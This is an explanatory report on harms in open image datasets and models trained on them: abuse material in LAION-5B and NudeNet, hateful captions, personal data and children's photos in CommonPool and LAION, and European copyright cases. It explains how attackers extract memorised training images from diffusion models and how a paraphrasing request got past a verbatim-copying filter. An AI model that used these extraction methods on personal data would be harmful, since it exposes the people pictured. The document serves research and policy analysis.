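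Some of the links led to large platforms such as Reddit and X. According to Thiel, this is because platforms usually check pictures when users upload them. A picture posted before a platform introduced these checks, or before the picture's hash entered the database, can stay online for years, and a web crawl will collect it.

### Rare images and false alarms

The 1,008 validated images amount to one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion links. Even a very accurate classifier struggles with something this rare. Suppose a classifier recognises every abuse image and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

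false alarms = 5,850,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,850,000

share of flagged links that are real = 1,008 / (5,850,000 + 1,008) ≈ 0.017 per cent

Reviewers would have to check about 5,800 flagged links to find each real instance, or about 1,800 if all 3,226 suspected instances were real.

Hash matching produces far fewer false alarms than a classifier, but it was too slow to run on the whole corpus. The PhotoDNA service allowed Thiel about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, while checking the 5.85 million flagged by the hypothetical classifier would take two weeks. Thiel therefore used classifier scores to choose which links to check first, and he never matched most of the corpus against PhotoDNA.

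Hash matching can also produce many false alarms at this scale. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of pieces of public content before using them to train its models, and removed and reported 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM. Human review confirmed only 4,376, and the other 99.6 per cent were false positives. An Amazon spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company had deliberately set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything.

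Such caution creates work for investigators at NCMEC, who have to deal with the reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child-safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could prevent police from finding victims and offenders. Amazon later told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it had given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them.

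### The takedown and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the organisation that European privacy law also required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION asked users to delete their copies or clean them.

LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn the organisation responsible first so that it can fix a fault before others exploit it. But LAION and its host had been slow to act on an earlier warning. Champandard told 404 Media that a user had reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, in August 2022. A LAION-5B engineer replied seven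 months later that the link was dead and that he had removed it because of its caption.

To clean the corpus, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION already had exact hashes of the pictures in LAION-5B, which it had computed in early 2023 so that users could tell if the picture at an address had been replaced. It could therefore compare the lists without opening any suspected links.

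C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports 2,236 links in total, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. LAION removed all 2,236, along with links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported on privacy grounds.

The corpus could contain more links to known CSAM than the 2,236 found by matching exact hashes. LAION's claims that this number is a "strict upper bound" and refutes estimates of many thousands are therefore too strong. If a website had resized or compressed an abuse image, its hash would differ from that of the copy in the charities' databases, and it would not match. The effect may be large, since Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes of images he had found through LAION-5B's links produced only 1,714 matches.

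LAION also subtracts the 1,008 links that Stanford validated from the total of 2,236, and infers that the other 1,228 or so were already dead. This follows only if Thiel had checked every link, which he had not. LAION is probably right that many were dead, since child-protection groups work to take known images offline.

In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. For the "research" version, it also removed about 65 million links that had both a very high unsafe score and a suspicious keyword. For the "research-safe" version, it set a much lower cut-off for the unsafe score, which removed most pornography and brought the total number of links removed to about 176 million, or 3 per cent of the original corpus. These wider filters may have removed many of the abuse images that exact hash matching missed, but nobody outside LAION has published a count of what remains.

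### Comparing the old and new versions

Removing a link from a public dataset can draw attention to it, because anyone with both versions can compare them and list what was removed. Thiel told Hendrix that he began the project hoping simply to delete the bad links, but then realised that the public record of changes would give readers a list of a few thousand addresses of abuse images.

Comparing LAION-5B with the research version reveals which links LAION removed, but its wider filters make the links to abuse images harder to find among them. The comparison gives about 65 million links, of which 2,236, or about one in 29,000, matched the hash lists, and many of those are dead. LAION therefore considers the comparison safe to share, and recommends that people with old copies use it to clean them.

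The protection is incomplete because comparing the cleaned version with the original reveals which links LAION removed. The list of removed links is about 90 times shorter than LAION-5B and consists of entries that LAION had reason to think unsafe, so links to abuse images make up a larger share of it. But an offender needs a copy of the original to make the comparison, and that copy already contains every link. The cleaned version adds little to the risk as long as LAION removes enough harmless links along with the illegal ones.

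### Pornographic and hateful content

Outside researchers first audited LAION's data within weeks of its initial release. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into LAION-400M's public search tool. Words for nationalities, family relationships and women often returned pornography, including images of rape.

The researchers also searched the captions directly, because a search tool can give a distorted picture of a dataset. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, 11,782 (34 per cent) had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION had tagged only 164 of those 11,782 as NSFW. The share with a sexual term was 28 per cent for "Latina" and 16 per cent for "Nun".

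These percentages are probably too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "sex", and a plain search for those letters also matches "photo", "hotel" and "Essex". The results from the search tool are better evidence that LAION-400M contained a lot of pornography. Google's researchers also found pornography, along with racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, when they audited the same dataset, which they had used to train an early version of their image generator Imagen. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version.

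Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger dataset is also a worse one. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, using 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. A language classifier gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They then calculated what they call the hate content rate:

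rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) / (captions checked)

The share of captions flagged was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, a difference of 46 captions per 100,000 and a relative increase of 15 per cent. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious increase of about 12 per cent, comparing the top of the likely range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger one. At 0.344 per cent, the whole of LAION-2B-en would contain about 8 million flagged captions.

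The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the dataset's larger size may not have caused it. Birhane and colleagues mention that LAION also used a looser CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, which could explain the increase, and may have drawn on worse parts of the web. The classifier also makes mistakes. It gave a political headline about government spending and illegal immigrants a hatefulness score of 0.9, so some flagged captions are ordinary news.

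The same audit showed that filtering pictures alone is not enough. After Birhane and colleagues removed every entry whose picture LAION's classifier rated as unsafe, 0.24 per cent of the remaining captions still scored as hateful. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures they accompanied were inoffensive. The researchers recommend that publishers check both the picture and the text and release the scores so that each user can choose a cut-off. A tool for illustrating children's books would need a stricter cut-off than one for stock photographs.

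Training on a larger dataset can make a model more biased, but does not always do so. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Birhane's group, which tested 14 CLIP-style models on photographs of faces. Training on the larger LAION-2B-en instead of LAION-400M made some large models 65 per cent more likely to label Black men as "criminal" and 69 per cent more likely to label Latino men that way. The same change made such labels less likely in some smaller models.

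### Later finds in other datasets

Thiel scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) noted that other public datasets might contain similar images. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found some in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the centre knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 show victims whom C3P or other organisations had already identified.

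That is about one picture in 1,000, thousands of times the rate that Thiel found in LAION-5B. The two searches used different methods and definitions, but much of the difference is probably because NudeNet's images came partly from pornography sites. NudeNet is also a hosted corpus, and Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, had offered it since June 2019. The site removed the images after C3P sent a notice.

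C3P found more than 250 academic works that used or cited NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset itself. The researchers who did so may have kept abuse images on their computers without knowing it. C3P had checked the dataset only for abuse images it already knew, so the dataset may contain more. C3P recommends that university ethics boards ask where training data comes from before they approve a project.

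### Legal limits on searching

The law makes it hard for dataset publishers to check their own data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess CSAM, as 404 Media explained in 2023. Online service providers must report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it, but they are not required to look for it. Careful checking therefore exposes a publisher to legal risk and work that it could avoid by checking less.

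Researchers get round this by relying on organisations with special permission. Canadian law has exceptions for research, so US researchers send material to C3P for verification. The IWF has an agreement with British prosecutors that lets it search for, view and keep abuse images. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility.

The law was less clear about people who download datasets. Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws generally concern intentional conduct, and that nobody was sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal files among nearly 6 billion. It was also unclear whether a list of links was illegal. Downloading the images was more clearly risky, since Thiel estimated that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, even in late 2023, would have had thousands of illegal images.

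### What the images do to a trained model

Nobody has measured how much the abuse images in LAION-5B affected the models trained on it. TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation* explains that, before the Stanford report, researchers thought image generators produced such material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel showed that some models might also have learned from images of real abuse. He thought these images probably influence a model's output, but that their presence does not prove they add much to its ability to combine the two subjects.

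Judging by the numbers, the older explanation could account for most of the ability. LAION's broader filter removed about 176 million links, over 50,000 for every suspected abuse image that Thiel found, and most of what it targeted was adult sexual content. An abuse image that appears many times could still have a disproportionate influence, because image generators can memorise repeated pictures. Thiel found multiple copies of some images and feared that a model could reproduce the likeness of particular victims.

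Thorn's case study for Partnership on AI (2024) treats CSAM as one of several reasons Stable Diffusion 1.5 is unusually dangerous. Another is that its developers trained it on sexual images of adults together with ordinary images of children. In response to the Stanford report, Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, said that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the corpus and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5.

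Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the abuse images, which no researcher could lawfully keep for that purpose without special permission. A lawful experiment could remove adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children instead. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) discusses proposals to remove all images of children from the training data of image generators. It reports that existing public tests for software that detects children used only pictures with visible faces, and it introduces a new test that also covers bodies and captions. Removing all images of children would leave a model unable to draw an ordinary family or classroom.

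There would be good reason to remove the abuse images even if they had no effect on any model. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that removing images of a child's abuse from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, makes a great difference to that child.

### Whether publication made things worse

The argument against publishing LAION-5B is that doing so gave people a single searchable file of links from across the web that they had no means of checking. Thiel told reporters that a crawl of the whole web should have stayed within a research project, or at least had far more checks before release. He also came to believe that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, though he accepted that some copies might be kept for research.

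Yet Thiel wants companies to make their training data available for public audit. He told Hendrix that he could do the study only because LAION had been open about its training material, and that he suspected similar problems in closed models. Champandard's tip also came from a caption that LAION had published.

Amazon's results support his suspicion about closed corpora. The company found 4,376 confirmed abuse images in data that came almost entirely from public sources, and other developers draw on the same web. NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also scan their training data, but outsiders cannot check how well any of them do it. One clear advantage of a closed corpus is that the company can delete an illegal file without leaving copies on thousands of other computers.

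LAION could have kept much of the benefit of openness with less of the harm by matching hashes before publishing. Its software downloaded every picture to compute the CLIP scores, so it could have computed an exact hash at the same time. Exact hashing alone found more than 1,100 matches with the charities' lists from 2024. The lists available in 2022 would have been shorter, and exact hashes would have missed altered copies. Perceptual hashes would have caught more of those, but LAION would have needed a faster way to compute them than the service Thiel used.

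## Personal data and memorised images

An open multimodal release can expose a person in two ways. Anyone can search the published corpus and find the person's photograph, name or documents. A model trained on the corpus may also reproduce them for a user who has never seen the corpus. This second risk exists for any model that outsiders can use, even if its developer keeps the data secret.

### Documents and faces in CommonPool

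DataComp CommonPool is a URL index of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, which its creators released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. They warned that it probably contained sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1 per cent of it, or 12.8 million pairs.

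Software read the text in the images and flagged possible names, card numbers and identity numbers. Many flags were wrong because the software mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers counted only the items they had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's.

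They also estimated how many people's résumés were in the corpus. Keyword searches found 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news article that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole corpus, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since keyword searches miss some résumés and some applicants have no public profile. Some résumés gave a home address, disability or criminal record. Others included details of people other than the applicant, such as children's dates of birth.

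Photographs can also contain hidden camera data, called Exif tags. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6 per cent.

To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using positions marked by a face detection program. Models trained on the blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. But users can switch off the blurring and use the published positions to extract the faces.

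The program also missed many faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where the first program had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854. For the whole corpus, that gives:

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

The likely range is 100 to 119 million, and this is a minimum because Rekognition also misses faces. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels and would be hard to recognise. However, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed a young child. Blurring a face also doesn't remove the person's name from the caption.

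### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B linked to 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In July it reported another 190, of children from Australia. By September it had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024).

Some captions made the children easy to trace. One gave the full names and ages of two boys, aged 3 and 4, and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) notes that this information did not seem to exist anywhere else on the internet. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

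Human Rights Watch found 720 children after reviewing fewer than 0.0001 per cent of the entries in the corpus, or fewer than about 5,850. This high proportion suggests that it looked where it expected to find children, so the result can't be scaled up to the whole corpus. The total number of children in the corpus is almost certainly higher than 720.

LAION removed all 399 links the group had sent it, although it maintains that only some of them contained private information. LAION also urged families to take the photographs off the web, arguing that this was the best protection against misuse. Deleting the original stops later users from downloading it from that address, but the caption stays in the published table, and other websites may have copies. Hong and colleagues traced one military document with a social security number to an account in the person's own name, and found the same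 image on a second site that CommonPool had indexed.

Removal requests also depend on people knowing that their data is in the corpus. Hugging Face offers a tool for searching CommonPool and requesting removal, but few people have reason to use it. LAION's search tool could also help a stranger gather pictures of someone. Even a successful request does not change models that developers have already trained.

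### Why "publicly available" does not settle the matter

The fact that a picture was already public, which developers often cite to defend web scraping, does not establish consent, because the person who posts a picture is often not the person in it. Schools and hired photographers uploaded some of the children's photographs. Even people who post their own pictures usually have a particular audience in mind. Hong and colleagues describe a student who gave a name and photograph to a news site for an article about a queer event and probably did not expect an AI developer to use them.

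The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting in which a person disclosed it, a principle she calls contextual integrity. Legal scholars say that scattered information has "practical obscurity" because it is hard to find even when it is technically public. A searchable corpus removes much of that protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is on a public website. An organisation subject to the GDPR that downloads a corpus and decides how to use it becomes a "controller" with its own duties. It needs a legal basis, which for scraped data usually means showing that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned. It must limit itself to the data it needs, inform people or at least publish a notice, and respond to requests for access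 and deletion. Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer could show it needed 136,000 résumés to train a general image model. They also think individual requests are almost unworkable, because the controller would have to find one person among billions of pictures.

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive information, such as data about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it does not apply to pictures that someone else posted. The GDPR still applies when only an index of the images and their captions is published, because a caption that names someone is personal data.

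California's privacy law exempts some public information if the business reasonably believes that the person lawfully made it public, or that it came from widely distributed media or government records. Hong and colleagues argue that a business cannot reasonably believe this about billions of items collected by an automated crawler. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. The GDPR makes some allowances for scientific research, which a university can use more easily than a company. The Human Rights Watch researcher told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law forbids processing children's data without a guardian's consent.

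### Copies from image generators

Memorisation means that a model has stored a training example closely enough for someone to reproduce it. The best-known test on image generators dates from January 2023. Nasr, Hayes, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted a generated picture a as a copy of a training picture b if the distance between them was at most 0.15:

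distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the colour values of matching pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 and the picture counts as a copy. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The definition is narrow, so Stable Diffusion could generate a recognisable picture of Barack Obama that did not count as a copy because it matched no single training photograph.

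Models are much more likely to memorise images that appear many times in their training data, so the team chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They had the model generate 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. Different random starting noise normally gives different images, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team treated them as probable copies and compared them with the original.

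"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (Carlini et al., 2023) reports recovering 94 of Stable Diffusion's training images by a distance measure, and 109 after also checking by eye. The larger figure is about one in 3,200 of the images tried. Those were the most duplicated images in the training data, so the rate for ordinary images is probably far lower. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates, and in 58 per cent the main subject was a recognisable person.

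The same method recovered a higher proportion of images from Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, extracting 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. The team also tried 500 unusual images in Imagen and recovered three that appeared only once in the training data. They recovered none of the 10,000 unusual images they tried in Stable Diffusion. Duplication is therefore a major cause of memorisation, but models can also memorise images that are not duplicated.

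*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how copying happens. At each step, an image generator makes one prediction without the prompt, u, and one with it, c. It then combines them, using a number w that sets how strongly to follow the prompt:

result = u + w × (c − u)

If training has led both predictions to the same stored picture, so that u = c = x, the bracket is zero and the result is x for any w. This also fits the 2023 finding that a memorised caption produces the same picture from different starting noise.

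### Private details in vision-language models

A vision-language model can learn private details from a photograph, even though it cannot return the photograph itself. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this by writing a "favourite number" on pictures of people, as a harmless substitute for something like a social security number. The training task was unrelated to the number and did not require the model to predict any part of the picture.

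The researchers then compared the model's error on a picture with the correct number to its error on one with another person's number. At first, the correct number gave the lower error no more often than chance. After 100 passes through the training data, it did so in about 70 per cent of comparisons. This is a weak signal after heavy repetition, and detecting a trace of the number is much easier than getting a model to state it. Still, the result shows that a model can absorb details its developers never meant to teach it. *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using invented private information.

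### Whether an open corpus makes extraction easier

Publishing the training data makes it easier to extract memorised images and to measure how much can be extracted. Nasr and colleagues used the published data to find duplicated images, prompted the model with their captions and compared the generated images with the originals. They could report how many images they had recovered from Imagen but could not show them, because its training data was secret. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) also observes that earlier attacks relied on outside help such as captions or access to the training set.

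Attackers do not always need the corpus or the weights to recover training images. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who further trained Stable Diffusion until it reproduced training images, without using the original captions. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered images from Midjourney v4, a commercial service with closed weights.

Open weights make some safeguards easier to avoid. According to *Unconsciously Forget* (2025), developers can largely prevent copying by changing how the model follows a prompt or by adjusting the prompt's numerical form. But these changes happen during image generation, so someone who has the weights can leave them out. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that such safeguards do not weaken its attack when the full weights are available.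 The attack targeted models that users had further trained on a small set of their own pictures and shared online.

An attacker who has the corpus has less reason to extract images from the model, since opening the links is simpler. Extraction matters more for pictures that are no longer online. In April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the CommonPool links that Hong and colleagues tried failed, though some of those sites were only blocking the download program. If the corpus is secret, extraction may be the only way for an outsider to see a training image.

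### Removing duplicates

Because models memorise repeated pictures most easily, the simplest remedy is to remove the repeats. Nasr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates, trained a new model and generated about a million images. The number of training pictures they recovered fell by 23 per cent, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect in models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely linked to duplication.

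Webster found that some newer systems still produced copies of training images after their developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Many were "template" copies, which match most of a training image but vary in some parts. A search for whole-picture matches can miss these.

Deduplication can also delete useful data. Xu and colleagues used perceptual hashes to remove duplicates from the standalone pictures in Apertus 1.5's training data. The hashes matched different documents with similar layouts, so the team skipped this step for later datasets of documents and other text-heavy images, which are also the kinds of image most likely to contain a résumé or a letter.

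Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee by limiting how much each training example can affect the model and adding noise to hide the remaining effect. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time.

### The Goldfish loss

Apertus uses a cheaper method, the Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, designed for text models. A language model normally learns from its errors in predicting every token from the ones before it. The Goldfish loss ignores the error on a fixed fraction of tokens, 1/k. With k = 4, it might treat an invented address like this:

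| Token | Anna | Weber | lives | at | 12 | Lake | Road | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error count? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The model still receives "12" as input when it predicts "Lake", but it is never trained to predict "12" after "at". When it later generates the sentence, it has to guess the house number. A wrong guess departs from the original text and may also change the words that follow.

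The choice of skipped tokens looks random but depends on the text. A hash function turns the preceding h tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and training skips the next token if the number is below 1/k. If a passage appears 50 times, training therefore skips the same tokens each time. If it skipped different ones, the model would eventually learn every token in the passage.

Hans and colleagues trained a model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training it memorised 84 of them word for word, and with the Goldfish loss (k = 4) it memorised none. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the method also worked on text models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, when training skipped half the tokens. However, the method does not hide whether a text was in the training data. In one of Hans and colleagues' tests, an attacker identified more than 60 per cent of the training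 texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of other texts.

Apertus skips far fewer tokens, 2 per cent, and bases each choice on the previous 50. *Apertus* (2025) reports that these settings kept word-for-word recall low in text models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The settings protect long passages better than short personal details. If each token has a 2 per cent chance of being skipped, the chance that n tokens contain no gap is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.6 per cent for a 256-token passage but 72 per cent for a 16-token address. An address that appears on several pages after different text will also have different gaps on each page, so the model may learn all of it.

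Preventing exact copies does not prevent every leak. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a filter blocked all word-for-word copying, but users could still obtain memorised text by asking for it in a slightly different style.

Apertus 1.5 extends the Goldfish loss, which skips some prediction targets during training, to images and audio. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it skips about 20 of the 1,024 codes. A copy with a few wrong blocks could still show a recognisable face, but the released models cannot generate images. They learned to predict image and audio codes only in the first training stage, and the team removed those outputs before release. The models could still describe in words what they had learned from a picture. The Goldfish loss may not prevent this, because in the favourite-number experiment the model learned from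 pictures that were never prediction targets.

Removing personal data before training would address the problem more directly, but Xu and colleagues describe this step only for text. For images and audio, they mostly relied on the original publishers' filtering. The text filter could therefore delete an address from a web page but leave the same address in a photographed letter. Hong and colleagues' methods could find some of these cases, but people had to check the results even for 12.8 million pictures, and the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's image data contains 821.6 million samples.

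## Copyright, consent and opt-outs

A photograph's copyright owner can normally decide who may copy it or show it to the public. Publishers of web-scale image datasets rarely ask permission, because billions of pictures have too many owners to contact. In Europe they rely on legal exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. One of these exceptions lets owners opt out. Building and releasing a model can involve five acts, each of which raises a separate legal question.

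| Act | Does it copy the work? | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a picture to analyse it | Yes, even if the user deletes it afterwards | Does a mining exception apply? |
| Publishing the picture's address | No | Did the owner agree to the copy at that address? |
| Publishing the picture itself | Yes, and it also offers the picture to the public | Has the owner licensed this? |
| Training a model on the picture | Yes, at least temporarily | Do the mining exceptions extend to training? |
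| Releasing the trained weights | Courts disagree | Do the weights contain a copy? |

EU law is much more lenient about links than about copies. In *Svensson* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that anyone may link to a work that its owner has made freely available online. Posting a link can still infringe copyright if the person posting it knows, or should know, that it leads to an unauthorised copy. A URL index therefore avoids most of the problems of a hosted corpus, but its publisher usually has to download the pictures to build it.

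### A photographer's case against LAION

In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in LAION's data. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that he asked LAION to remove them, and that LAION replied that it held only links. The published table did contain only links, but LAION had downloaded every picture to compare it with its caption, and Kneschke sued over the download of one photograph.

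*German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), published by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, gives the court's account of the facts in English. According to that account, LAION downloaded a preview of the photograph from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Two exceptions in German copyright law could justify the download. Both come from a 2019 EU directive, so other member states have similar rules.

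- The general exception lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved this use. For works online, the reservation counts only if it is machine-readable.
- The research exception lets universities, institutes and other non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific mining. Rights holders cannot opt out of it.

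The three-step test further limits both exceptions. They apply only in certain special cases and must not interfere with the normal sale and licensing of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

Hamburg's regional court ruled on the case in September 2024. In *German Court finds LAION’s copying of images non-infringing*, Brüß (2024) says the ruling is apparently the first European decision on these exceptions. Kneschke had argued that lawmakers were not thinking of AI when they wrote them. According to the judgment, reproduced in Dalloz Actualité (2024), he also argued that mining should only uncover information hidden in data, but that LAION's scraping served to exploit the pictures' creative content and ultimately to make competing products.

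The court dismissed the suit under the research exception, so it did not have to decide whether the agency's ban made the general exception unavailable. It was inclined to think, however, that a ban written in ordinary language could be machine-readable, because modern software can interpret such text.

### Why the agency's ban did not count

Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and found that both exceptions applied. It reasoned that LAION's software had analysed the photograph to check whether the caption matched it, and that the result was the kind of information the exception covers. The court therefore did not need to decide whether later model training was also mining. It still rejected the argument that the exceptions do not cover AI training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

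The appeal court was stricter than the regional court about opt-outs. A program could have downloaded the agency's ban from the website's source code, but Hogan Lovells explains that the program also had to be able to understand it. The ban mentioned scraping, indexing and caching but not text and data mining, so a reader had to infer that it covered mining. The court held that software could not make this inference in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown otherwise.

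This reasoning depends on the date of the download. Language models can now identify what a website's terms of use forbid, and photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) notes that the court expressly left open what a valid opt-out requires today. This matters to anyone who uses a URL index, because each user downloads the pictures again. A company that fetched Kneschke's photograph through LAION's index in 2026 would make a new copy, and a court might expect its software to have detected the ban.

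### The Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case concerned only the creation of the dataset, regardless of whether anyone had later trained a model on it. He also confirmed that the download was a copy, which left open whether an exception justified it.

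Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Kneschke's lawyer said mining means analysing large amounts of data, but LAION had only compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining, because it produced the information that the picture and caption matched. LAION ran the same comparison on tens of billions of pairs, so Kneschke's objection works only if the court considers each pair in isolation.

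Koch said that the court must refer any open question about the EU directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. He did not set a date for the decision at the hearing, but Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) later gave it as 17 December 2026. If the court refers the case to Luxembourg, a final judgment could be far off.

The Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, which the Hungarian news publisher Like Company brought against Google over the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered an opinion on 3 November. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he accepts that training a language model on works involves copying them, but he considers that the mining exception can permit this and that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the exception. Rhein-Zeitung's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) quotes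 him as calling such training "freely permissible" under the exception.

This supports LAION, because Kneschke's broadest argument is that the exceptions were never meant for AI. But the opinion does not bind the judges. Szpunar also considers the questions about training inadmissible in this case, so the court may not answer them.

### Copies inside a trained model

Even if the law allows developers to copy a work for training, the finished model may contain a copy of it. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions on whether models contain such copies.

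In November 2025 Munich's regional court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court compared the lyrics with the output and concluded that the model had memorised them. According to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, the court found infringement both in the model, which contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and in the chatbot's answers. The court accepted that the general mining exception can cover copying to assemble a training corpus, but refused to extend it to the training itself. That refusal is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's opinion.

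On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a US company that generates songs. GEMA had shown that Suno could produce close imitations of hits such as "Daddy Cool". The court held that a model contains an unlawful copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the whole work, even though no user can see the work inside the model. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* adds that the judges rejected the mining exception partly because Suno had acquired entire works rather than just extracting data about them.

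LAION also downloaded whole files, so that part of the reasoning conflicts with the Hamburg rulings unless the difference is that LAION discarded the files after analysing them. The LG München I (2026) order also covers training in the United States, where it forbids Suno from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train a music generator. Suno faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It has said it will appeal.

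In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy under British law, because the model's weights do not store Getty's photographs and represent only patterns learned from them. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

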